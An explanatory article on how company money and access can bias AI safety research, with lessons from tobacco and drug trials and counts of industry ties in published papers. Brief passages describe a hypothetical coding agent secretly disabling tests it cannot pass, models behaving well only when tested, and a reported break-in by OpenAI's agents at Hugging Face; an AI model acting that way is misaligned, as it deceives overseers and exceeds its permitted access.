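# Commercial interests and the independence of AI safety research

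## How commercial interests can reach safety research

AI safety research is the study of whether artificial intelligence systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. One part, alignment research, aims to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers, the companies that build and sell the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, do much of this work themselves. Much of the rest depends on their models, money or permission. A developer earns more by releasing a model sooner, but safety research may turn up a reason to hold the model back. Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem, known as a conflict of interest, for decades.

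### Conflict of interest

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter that a committee of the US Institute of Medicine wrote in 2009, defines a conflict of interest as a situation that carries a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgements about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional is there to serve, which for a researcher is valid research. Secondary interests are the other things a person may want from the job, such as money, promotion, recognition or a favour for a student.

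The committee regards most secondary interests as legitimate and objects only when they carry more weight in a professional decision than the primary interest does. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate than ambition or friendship, and the committee does not claim that money corrupts more than they do.

A safety tester who owns shares in the company whose model she tests has a conflict of interest from the day she gets the shares, even if she later writes a harsh report on the model. Saying that she has a conflict is, in the committee's words, "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional".

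The committee rejects judging people with a conflict of interest by their motives or the quality of their work, though such people often ask for this and say that money would never sway them. Outsiders usually cannot establish motives, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Most people who rely on research cannot judge its quality, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. People can also honestly misjudge whether money influences them. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) reviews psychological work in which physicians believed that small gifts did not affect them, although their behaviour changed measurably. It also cites evidence that disclosure, the usual remedy, can backfire because some readers trust an expert more after a disclosure and some experts feel freer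 to exaggerate after making one.

The committee distinguishes a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two primary interests collide. A common example in safety research is a developer that finds its model can help with a biological weapon. The developer has a duty to inform the public and a duty not to hand out instructions. Withholding the details may be right, but it may also spare the company some embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell the two reasons apart.

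### Five routes of influence

In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) describe how technology companies shape research on their own products, and stress that the companies' methods seldom involve fraud. Most of their evidence concerns social media, but the same mechanisms apply to AI safety research, which commercial interests can reach by five routes: the choice of topic, the design of the study, control over publication, access to models and data, and hiring and pay.

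Suppose a developer offers ten university grants for studies of how criminals trick chatbots into helping them, and none for studies of whether its own training methods teach models to deceive. All ten teams do careful, honest work. A few years later there are many papers on criminals and few on training, and a legislator who reads them all concludes that users are the problem. This is an agenda effect, an influence on which questions people study rather than on what answers they find. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in Coca-Cola's funding of research on sedentary lifestyles and obesity, and in social media companies' preference for studies of user behaviour over studies of platform design. Checking papers one at a time will not reveal an agenda effect, since every paper may be sound.

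Study design leaves more room for commercial influence than outsiders tend to assume. Imagine a team that measures how often a coding agent secretly disables a test it cannot pass. The agent does this once in 500 runs on half-hour tasks and once in 20 on day-long tasks. The launch is three weeks away and the short tasks are cheaper, so the team uses those and reports a rate of 0.2%, which is accurate only for short tasks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a real case at Meta, where internal research on the well-being benefits of Facebook accepted results at a lenient threshold (p below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a result less than one time in ten). A collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election used a much stricter standard for possible harms. It found 2.6% fewer votes for Trump among people who left the platform, with a raw p of 0.015, but classed the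 result as not significant because correction for multiple comparisons raised the figure to 0.076. Such correction is sound practice, and the complaint is that benefits got the easier test, though an internal team and an outside collaboration could differ in this way without anyone planning it. In medicine, where there are far more studies to compare, researchers have measured a funding effect, the tendency of studies paid for by an interested party to favour it more often than other studies do.

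Control over publication can distort the evidence even when every study is well designed. Say a company runs six trials of a system for detecting sabotage by its AI agents. The system works in two and fails in four, and the company's reviewers clear the two successes for release while the failures wait for "further analysis". Readers then see only the successes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could find no published Facebook study of a failed intervention against hate speech, although the company has presumably tried some that failed. The effect also starts before the review. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for its December 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that expecting to be refused permission to publish influenced which projects people were willing to begin.

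Researchers outside the company first face the question of access. In an invented but ordinary case, an evaluator (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety practices) can use a new model for one week, through a chat window, with the safety filters on. It cannot see the training data or the model's internal reasoning, so its report covers only what a week of chatting can show. The report is critical, and the developer does not invite the evaluator to test its next model. The evaluator had no right to be invited, but its competitors have noticed that it published a critical report and was not asked back.

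Social media research shows that depending on a company for access can cause problems even when the company does not openly refuse it. In the 2020 election project, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the project's independent observer called the result "independence by permission". During the study, Meta was also running 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not disclose when they first published. In an earlier data-sharing programme, academics waited almost two years for data and learned only after several papers that the dataset lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate, but the academics had no other source to check the data against.

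The prospect of a job can also influence research, even if no company asks for changes. For example, a doctoral student writing a chapter on weak safety tests at two named developers might remove the names because both hire in the spring, leaving a general discussion of testing. According to Transformer, the average computer science doctoral stipend is roughly a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff, so the incentive is considerable. For researchers already at a developer, being paid in company shares means that a damaging finding can reduce their own wealth.

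Hiring can also change a field without changing anyone's mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial selection" for a company's support of researchers who already sincerely hold views or use methods that suit it. Those researchers get more data, publish more, and later become editors and reviewers. A company that wanted to hear that current methods will suffice could largely achieve this by recruiting people who already believe it.

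### Who does safety research, and who pays

Developers employ the best-resourced safety teams but do not publish their size. The newest count appeared in March 2026 in a Bloomberg column by Parmy Olson, which Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*. After the companies declined to give figures, Olson asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people in safety work among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. Anthropic employed 119 of them.

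Glass.ai's count of 373 includes temporary fellows, people who report bugs for a reward, and staff who protect users' mental health, so not everyone in it does safety research in the sense used here. It also misses some people because it relies on public profiles. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, and Anthropic said that safety work runs through all its key teams, but none offered a better number. The developers pay these salaries out of their revenue and investment.

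University groups rely on public grants, foundation gifts and company support. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment research, which pushes academics towards foundations and companies. Some company support comes as free use of models, computing power or non-public information, which does not appear in any grant total.

The non-profits, including Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the evaluator METR, depend on a few donors. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents* puts the couple's giving at more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, but that covers all causes, and global health has received the largest share over the years. Redwood, which investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at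 the AI company Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*.

A newer funder, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, is much closer to the industry because it holds 26% of OpenAI. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion that year, as Observer reported in *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In 2024 it paid out about $7.6 million, including $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for alignment research. The $1 billion also covers disease research, jobs and community programmes, and the foundation has not said how much will go to safety. Its stake in OpenAI was worth around $130 billion at the time of the announcement, so the amount it can spend on scrutiny of AI companies rises and falls with OpenAI's value.

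Taxes fund government institutes such as the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States, so these institutes do not depend on company money. But they too need a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release.

### The case for company involvement

The main argument against moving all safety research out of AI companies is that the most capable models exist only inside them. Anyone can question a released chatbot, but many safety problems require more access. To learn whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test, a researcher may want to read its internal computations, retrain it on altered data, or compare versions from different stages of training. Developers can do all of this months before release, when findings are most useful. They also know what went into the training data, so they can tell whether a model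 worked out the answer to a safety test or merely remembered it.

Commercial interests can also reach safety research through computing power. Transformer estimates that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to research cited in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023), and in 2021 Google spent more on its DeepMind subsidiary than the US government spent on all non-military AI. A safety technique that works on a small university model may fail on a large one, so researchers need to test it on large models too.

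A safety method protects people only if developers adopt it. Researchers inside a company know which methods would slow the product too much or fail on real traffic, and they can argue for changes directly to the people who decide on them. Despite their warnings, Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject a complete separation of companies and universities because collaboration moves academic ideas into products and gives academics data they could not otherwise get. They add that companies are often the first to notice harm from their own products.

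Companies also produce good research. Hagendorff and Meding examined almost 11,000 machine learning papers from 2015 to 2019 and found that companies published on new topics about two years before universities did, and that company papers paid no less attention to social impact. Aitken and colleagues cite evidence that academics with industry funding publish more, and they warn that heavy reliance on companies does not by itself prove capture. Some commercial incentives even help safety research. Customers do not want an agent that ignores instructions or deletes their files, so developers have their own reasons to fund part of alignment research. Researchers outside companies have secondary interests too, such as a professor's interest in publishing or a non-profit's interest in winning its next grant.

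These are good arguments that safety researchers need models, computing power and a way to get their methods adopted, but they don't establish that the developer must employ the researchers or approve what they publish. The access argument is also weaker in practice, since some company employees told Transformer that they had little more access than academics. Public computing programmes could narrow the resource gap, but they wouldn't give researchers access to closed models.

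### When the regulated party holds the evidence

Governments usually regulate a product after someone has shown that it does harm. For AI, the companies that would be regulated hold much of the evidence needed to show this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to a world in which only oil companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate, and had a legal right to keep it private. A company in that position can avoid finding evidence of harm by not looking for it, without falsifying anything. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers against gathering sensitive data, including data about children who used its virtual reality headsets. They also said that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy.

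Unlike tobacco and oil executives, the leaders of AI developers often talk about catastrophic risk in public, which complicates the comparison between the industries. Transformer describes this as a subtler form of misdirection, in which a company advertises the danger and then presents itself as the one to handle it. Whether or not that reading is right, the bias could run in more than one direction, because a report that a model is alarmingly capable may help to sell it, while a report that the company's safeguards do not work will not.

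Developers also help decide how much evidence a government needs to intervene. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated in autumn 2026. To halt the training of a model, the Commerce Secretary would have to go to a single federal court, establish an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would be enough. The order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also bar states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or obtain independent evaluations. Wiblin opposes the bill, and there are ordinary legal reasons for making it hard to shut down a company's work. But a government could hardly make such a case without information from inside the developer, and the draft would remove some ways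 of getting it.

How far any particular piece of safety research is exposed to these pressures depends on its terms, and four questions bring most of them out:

- Who pays for the work, counting salaries, shares and free use of models as well as grants?
- Who chooses the question, and with it the method and the measure of success?
- Who controls access to the model and the data, and can that party withdraw it after an unwelcome result?
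- Who can stop publication, or delay it until the result no longer matters?

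## What company money did to tobacco and drug research

Tobacco companies paid for research on passive smoking, chose many of its questions, held the data and often decided what was published. Lawsuits later forced them to release millions of internal documents, so outsiders can study their motives as well as their results. In drug research, companies and public bodies test similar products by similar methods, so researchers can compare how often each group's results favor the manufacturer.

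### Reviews of passive smoking

By the 1990s, reviews of the research on passive smoking had reached opposite conclusions about whether it harmed health. In 1998 Barnes and Bero examined 106 reviews to find out why. They recorded each one's conclusion, methodological quality, peer-review status, topic and year, and whether its author had ties to the tobacco industry. Bero later reported in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, that only the tobacco tie was associated with the conclusion. Reviews that found no harm were about 90 times more likely to have tobacco funding than reviews that found harm.

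The figure of 90 is a ratio of odds, which makes the gap look larger than a ratio of percentages would. Suppose, with invented counts, that 30 of 40 reviews that found no harm had tobacco ties, compared with 2 of 62 reviews that found harm. The odds of having ties are 3 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 30 in the second, and dividing the first by the second gives 90. The percentages are 75% and about 3%, a ratio of about 23, which is still very large.

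The comparison can't show whether money changed the reviewers' minds or the industry found people who already doubted the danger. The industry's internal documents show that it sought out scientists. In 1978 a report for its trade association recommended developing and publicising medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless. Notes from a 1988 meeting in London describe a plan for teams of scientists in key countries, organised by a national coordinator and American lawyers, to "keep the controversy alive".

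The industry also paid for research that had little to do with smoking. From 1989 to 1993, its Center for Indoor Air Research gave $11.2 million to projects reviewed by a scientific board, and 70% of those projects examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives chose a second group of projects, which received $4.0 million. Almost two-thirds of these concerned passive smoking, but most of the group measured people's exposure rather than the effects on their health. Bero suspects that the board-reviewed projects gave the industry credibility and drew attention away from tobacco smoke, while the executives' projects produced material for hearings and lawsuits.

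Some of this work was dishonest. A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in one study that the centre paid for. In Japan, a tobacco law firm managed a study that the industry wanted to counter an influential paper linking passive smoking to lung cancer. An industry consultant published it as sole author, and one of the original Japanese investigators later showed that the full data led to a different conclusion. Abdalla and Abdalla have compared technology companies with tobacco companies, but research can favour a sponsor without fabrication, and drug trials show more clearly how that happens.

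### Sponsored drug trials

The broadest evidence is in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from Cochrane, a network that compiles reviews of medical evidence. Lundh, Lexchin, Bero and colleagues updated it in 2017. It covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other backers. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers drew on more than 8,000 trials.

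The team's main measure was the risk ratio, the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
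| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. This funding effect is far smaller than the one Barnes and Bero found for tobacco, but it appears across a whole field. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The interval for harms is so wide that it provides almost no information.

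Sponsored studies also did no worse on the usual checks of method and did better on blinding (keeping patients or staff unaware of who gets which treatment). A reader who graded each trial with a standard checklist would therefore miss the problem. Medical Xpress (2017) reported Bero's concern that no standard tool for judging such studies counted sponsorship as a source of bias.

Part of the gap could be innocent. A company may pay for a large trial only when earlier results look promising, while a public agency may prefer questions that are still open. The company's trials would then get favorable results more often without any wrongdoing. But this doesn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often, since a promising drug should produce both good results and good conclusions.

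*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* gives newer figures for 409 trials with at least some company funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by companies and 80% of those with mixed funding. The paper did not compare these with trials that had no company funding, so the percentages can't show how large the funding effect is now.

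### How an honest trial can favour its sponsor

Suppose a company has a new painkiller that is exactly as good as an older rival at the rival's normal dose of 40 mg. The new drug would beat a placebo. It would also relieve more pain than 20 mg of the rival and cause fewer side effects than 80 mg. Only a trial against 40 mg would show a tie, and the company has no reason to pay for that one. The trials it does run could all be randomised, blinded and accurately reported.

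*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most company-funded trials compared the product with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can be useful, and regulators may want a placebo comparison, but these trials don't show whether a doctor should switch patients from a competitor's drug.

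A sponsor can also make a drug look effective through the choice of which outcome to emphasize. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the published paper presents that outcome as the one the trial was designed to test, the drug will appear to work. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites internal company documents on the drug gabapentin as evidence that published reports of sponsored trials can depart from their protocols, the plans that researchers write beforehand.

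A company can also withhold results. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970 to study the effects of tobacco smoke on animals. Bero describes how the laboratory's coordinator sent findings to executives in the United States, who decided what to release. Studies suggesting that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales went unpublished, while a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea was published.

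Sponsors also shape the evidence before any trial begins by influencing which questions researchers study. Fabbri and colleagues examined research projects sponsored by the food industry. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40% of these projects focused on lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health, and 10% focused on highly processed food.

### Changing a field without changing anyone's mind

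All these methods require somebody to make a choice that suits the sponsor. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), Holman and Bruner argue that a company can bias a field even when every researcher chooses honestly, by supporting those whose methods already suit it. They call this industrial selection.

One historical case concerns drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Irregular beats precede most heart attacks, so many cardiologists assumed that suppressing them would prevent attacks, and doctors prescribed the drugs widely. A large randomised study, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), then showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. One estimate is that they caused at least tens of thousands of deaths.

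Cardiologists had disagreed for years about how to test these drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard treated only high-risk patients and counted deaths, which was slow and expensive. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether a drug suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Their measure was a surrogate endpoint, a stand-in for the outcome that matters, and surrogates can mislead. The medical newsletter Sensible Medicine describes a small British trial in 1980 in which lorcainide worked well against irregular beats, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died.

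Drug companies approached researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding and, according to Holman and Bruner, his views were the same as before he received it. Funded researchers published more, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and the quick test became the default even for researchers without company money. Companies did not have to suppress Lown's approach because they could decline to fund it.

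One could still suspect that the money had swayed people without their noticing. To rule this out, Holman and Bruner built a computer model of 20 researchers whose judgement money cannot affect. The researchers choose between no treatment (A), which truly succeeds 50% of the time, and a drug (B), which succeeds 45% of the time. The model works as follows:

- In each round, every researcher tests the option that he or she currently believes is better, between 50 and 100 times, and updates that belief by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) using the results of colleagues as well.
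- Researchers use different methods, so each one's observed success rates vary around the true ones. A lenient method may show the drug succeeding 52% of the time.
- Occasionally a researcher leaves. The newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, and the chance of copying any one person equals that person's share of all the tests in the field.
- The company pays for extra tests by any researcher whose method shows the drug succeeding more often than some threshold, such as 48%.

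In the simulations, company funding made the field less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding made this worse. The effect disappeared when all researchers used the same method, because the company could no longer select researchers by their method.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, ten researchers each test the drug on 50 patients a year. Six use a strict method and see the drug succeed 45% of the time, while four use a lenient method and see it succeed 55% of the time. Everyone agrees that 50% of patients do well without the drug. The company then pays for 100 extra tests by each of the four researchers using the lenient method. Later, a public agency has money for 300 more tests. It can either give all the money to the most productive researchers or ignore company-paid work and divide the money equally.

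| Situation | Lenient tests | Strict tests | Apparent success of the drug | Chance that a newcomer learns the lenient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No company money | 200 | 300 | 49.0% | 40% |
| Company pays four researchers | 600 | 300 | 51.7% | 67% |
| Public money goes to the most productive as well | 900 | 300 | 52.5% | 75% |
| Public money ignores company-paid work instead | 720 | 480 | 51.0% | 60% |

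Company money makes the drug look slightly better than nothing instead of slightly worse, although no one has altered a result or changed their mind about method. If the public agency rewards output, it makes the problem worse, because the company has already paid for much of that output. Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in their full model. The field became considerably more reliable when a public funder discounted company-funded work. They concede that researchers might resist such a rule. It would also penalise good company-funded work.

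The model shows only that industrial selection can happen. How often it happens depends on how much methods differ and how freely newcomers choose their teachers. But AI safety research also has surrogate measures. A team can measure in an afternoon how often an AI model refuses a list of dangerous requests, while finding out whether the model gives criminals real help could take a year. A developer could influence the field's findings by preferring to fund the quicker studies, without asking anyone to change a conclusion.

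### What trial registration achieved

Medicine has responded to selective reporting mainly by registering trials. A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database in which researchers declare a trial's purpose, design and main outcome. In the early 2000s, many leading journals began refusing to publish trials that hadn't been registered in advance. A team that declares "deaths within five years" as its main outcome can't quietly replace it with "blood pressure after six weeks", and anyone can see which registered trials never produced a paper.

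Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared trial results before and after this change. They collected 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all had been registered, and only 2 (8%) found a significant benefit. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0005).

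Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. Without registration, researchers might have presented that measure as the main result, and the success rate might have looked similar to the rate before 2000.

This is good evidence that registration matters, but it doesn't prove that registration caused the fall. No one randomly assigned trials to register, whereas economists did randomly assign new rules to pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. At about the same time, ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became much more involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin think tougher comparisons are unlikely to explain the fall, since the share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% before and 64% after). They also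 say that their study design does not allow causal conclusions.

Very large trials often fail to show a significant benefit anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 such trials, about 28%, significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. That is well below 57% but well above 8%.

The heart trials are weaker evidence about company money than they may seem, because a public agency was the main funder of all of them. Companies had contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, and nearly all of those found no benefit. Registration therefore seems to have limited a temptation that publicly funded researchers also face. Kaplan and Irvin warn that their results may not extend to trials that a company designs and runs alone.

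Registration also does not prevent every form of influence. A company can register a trial that compares its drug with a weak alternative, and the 1980s trials that counted irregular heartbeats could all have been registered without saving any patients. Registration rules also need enforcement. *Exploring the Asymmetrical Relationship Between the Power of Finance Bias and Evidence* (Howick, 2019) argues that those with financial power can ignore rules of evidence almost freely when no political force backs the rules.

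### Which way an AI company's interests push

To measure a funding effect, a researcher first has to say which results favour the sponsor. This is easy for a drug, because the manufacturer gains when a trial finds that its product works and is safe, but people disagree about which results favour an AI company.

One view is that AI developers are in much the same position as drug makers, since an alarming test result can delay a release and drive customers away. On this view, company research will tend to understate danger, especially when the problem would be expensive to fix.

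The opposing view is that AI companies can benefit from reporting danger. When a developer warns that its model can find security holes that human experts miss, it also advertises the model's abilities. The warning may also encourage legislators to require costly tests that a large company can afford but a start-up cannot. A drug maker gets no similar benefit from announcing that its heart medicine might kill people. If this view is right, company research will tend to exaggerate danger, at least the kind that comes from a model's abilities.

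The two views are more compatible than they first appear. A developer probably profits most from the message that its model is powerful enough to be dangerous and that its safeguards work. It could then have an interest in overstating the danger and understating doubts about the safeguards, even within one report. The argument about regulation is weaker. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have made it hard for the government to halt training and would have stopped states from requiring independent evaluations. Those are odd provisions for a company to propose if it mainly wanted to burden its rivals. Still, that is one bill from one company, and a uniform federal rule can suit a large firm for other reasons.

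Sincere belief complicates both views, since many people who work on safety at AI developers may warn of danger because they think it is real. Industrial selection could also leave a developer with researchers who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and that careful companies should build it first.

Comparing how researchers with and without industry ties assess the same models could help to separate these explanations, if each kind of finding were counted separately. If developers behave like drug makers, researchers with ties should report fewer dangerous abilities and fewer safeguard failures. If reports of danger serve as advertising, researchers with ties should report more dangerous abilities but still fewer safeguard failures. If developers aim to burden rivals, researchers with ties should find the worst risks in the kinds of model that rivals offer, such as those anyone can download,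 and recommend limits that their own company already meets.

Such a comparison would need care. Company researchers may find more dangerous abilities because they have better access, and a non-profit that raises money to reduce AI risk has its own reason to find them. Registering all tests in advance would help, because readers could then notice a missing result, whether it suggested danger or safety.

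A company's response to a warning is also evidence of its motives. A developer that delays a profitable product because of a test result gives up sales it might have kept by publishing the result on launch day. But even a delay can bring good publicity, so the most direct evidence of motive would be what executives wrote to one another when deciding whether to publish. For tobacco, that evidence came out through whistle-blowers and lawsuits, decades after the research began.

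## Industry ties and research topics in published papers

Researchers who study how technology companies influence science rarely see executives' messages to one another, so they work from public records such as CVs, funding statements and lists of co-authors. They can use these to count how many researchers have industry ties and to compare the topics that companies and universities publish on, but it is much harder to find out whether a tie changed a result. A researcher has an industry tie if they receive funding or free access from a company with a stake in the results, work for it, own its shares or co-author papers with its staff.

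### How many researchers have ties

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, made an early count of computer science professors funded by large technology companies. The title plays on Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit scientists. Abdalla and Abdalla listed all 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and searched their websites and CVs for funding from 14 companies. They could establish the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies at some point in their careers. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI since 2015, 19 out of 33 (58%) had received such funding.

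The 58% excludes 16 ethics researchers whose funding was unknown. The true share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of them had company funding, to 71%, if all of them did. In the same tables, 58% of AI professors in general (48 of 83) had company funding, so those who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have it than their colleagues.

Citations of the project can omit these qualifications. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites it as showing that a large majority of computer science academics have taken money from big technology companies or worked for them. The project covered 267 professors at four elite universities. Of the 148 whose history was known, 125 (84%) had such ties. Those 125 are 47% of all 267 professors.

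Abdalla and Abdalla also looked at who leads the discussion of AI ethics. Ten of the 17 position papers they found in *Nature* and *Science* on AI's effects on society had an author with past financial ties to the companies. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had an organiser with a current or recent position at one of the companies. The exception was a workshop on financial services, which featured four heads of AI from big banks. Abdalla and Abdalla had no internal documents showing that the companies meant to steer anyone, so they do not claim this.

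Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, counted industry ties more carefully in a different field. They examined 295 papers on social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. For each author, they looked for every year when that person had received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or written a paper with their employees. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of academic papers, and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked every funding and employment tie by hand.

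A paper counted as tied to industry if at least one author had an industry tie within the journal's disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

| What the search found | Share of the 295 papers |
|---|---|
| A company employee among the authors | 8% |
| A declared competing interest | 13% |
| A tie visible anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| A tie in the paper or in public records | 49% |

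The authors declared no competing interests in 227 of the papers, but 42% of those papers had industry ties. The disclosure rate did not clearly improve over time.

Past co-authorship was the most common kind of tie, and people can reasonably disagree about whether once writing a paper with a Google employee is worth declaring. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a similar mix of ties among those that were disclosed and those that were not. If authors generally thought co-authorship didn't need declaring, the undisclosed ties would be mostly co-authorships and the disclosed ones mostly grants and jobs. Authors therefore do not seem to have followed an unwritten rule about which ties count, although this doesn't settle whether co-authorship biases anyone.

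Only 21% of authors had a tie, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. But almost all authors with six or more papers in these journals had a tie. Companies may seek out prominent researchers, or company data and money may help researchers become prominent. The count is consistent with both explanations.

Prominent researchers also judge other people's papers. Academics edited 167 of the papers, and 35% of these had an editor with a recent tie that the published paper did not mention. Among papers handled by editors with ties, 11% had an author who had recently written a paper with the editor. The team found no such case among editors without ties.

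Reviewers are usually anonymous, but 49 of the papers named some of theirs. About 30% of these 82 reviewers had recent ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues used this figure to estimate the share of all 295 papers that had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie. Authors or editors had known ties in 194 papers. If each of the other 101 had two reviewers, and each reviewer had a 30% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one had a tie is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. That would add about 51 papers and bring the total to roughly 83%. The published estimate is slightly lower, at 79.9%, with a 95% range from 74% to 85%.

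The 80% figure is much less certain than the 49%. It depends on assuming that reviewers who agree to be named resemble those who don't, and it includes papers as exposed to industry influence even if the only tie is a reviewer's. On the other hand, public records miss many industry ties. When the team checked editors' CVs, only 14% of the years of company funding listed there also appeared in the public sources. Shares, consulting and unrestricted gifts are even harder to find.

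### Which topics companies study

If company money influences what researchers study, papers with industry ties should differ in topic from papers without them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers in their sample into five groups by shared references. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of which consists of experiments with false headlines. They were scarce in research on platform dynamics, the work most likely to reveal harm from a platform's own design. In mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis, the share of papers with ties was about what one would expect by chance.

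This pattern could arise if companies preferred research about users to research about products, or if people who study false headlines needed company data more often.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the topics of company and university papers on generative AI. It covered 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A keyword search and then an OpenAI model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, a broader category than safety research because it includes subjects such as bias and privacy. The model then sorted these papers into eight categories based on their titles and abstracts. A company whose staff made up half of a paper's authors got credit for half a paper.

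Companies published mostly on alignment and testing, which are mainly done before a product's release. They published little on policy, the safety of AI agents, or how products affect people once in use, and most research on bias came from universities. Overall, safety and reliability research made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for keywords on eight risks and settings that they considered important after release. About 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. These rates are the paper's counts divided by each group's total output (1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers).

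| Subject | University papers | Company papers | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Hiring, advertising and marketing | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
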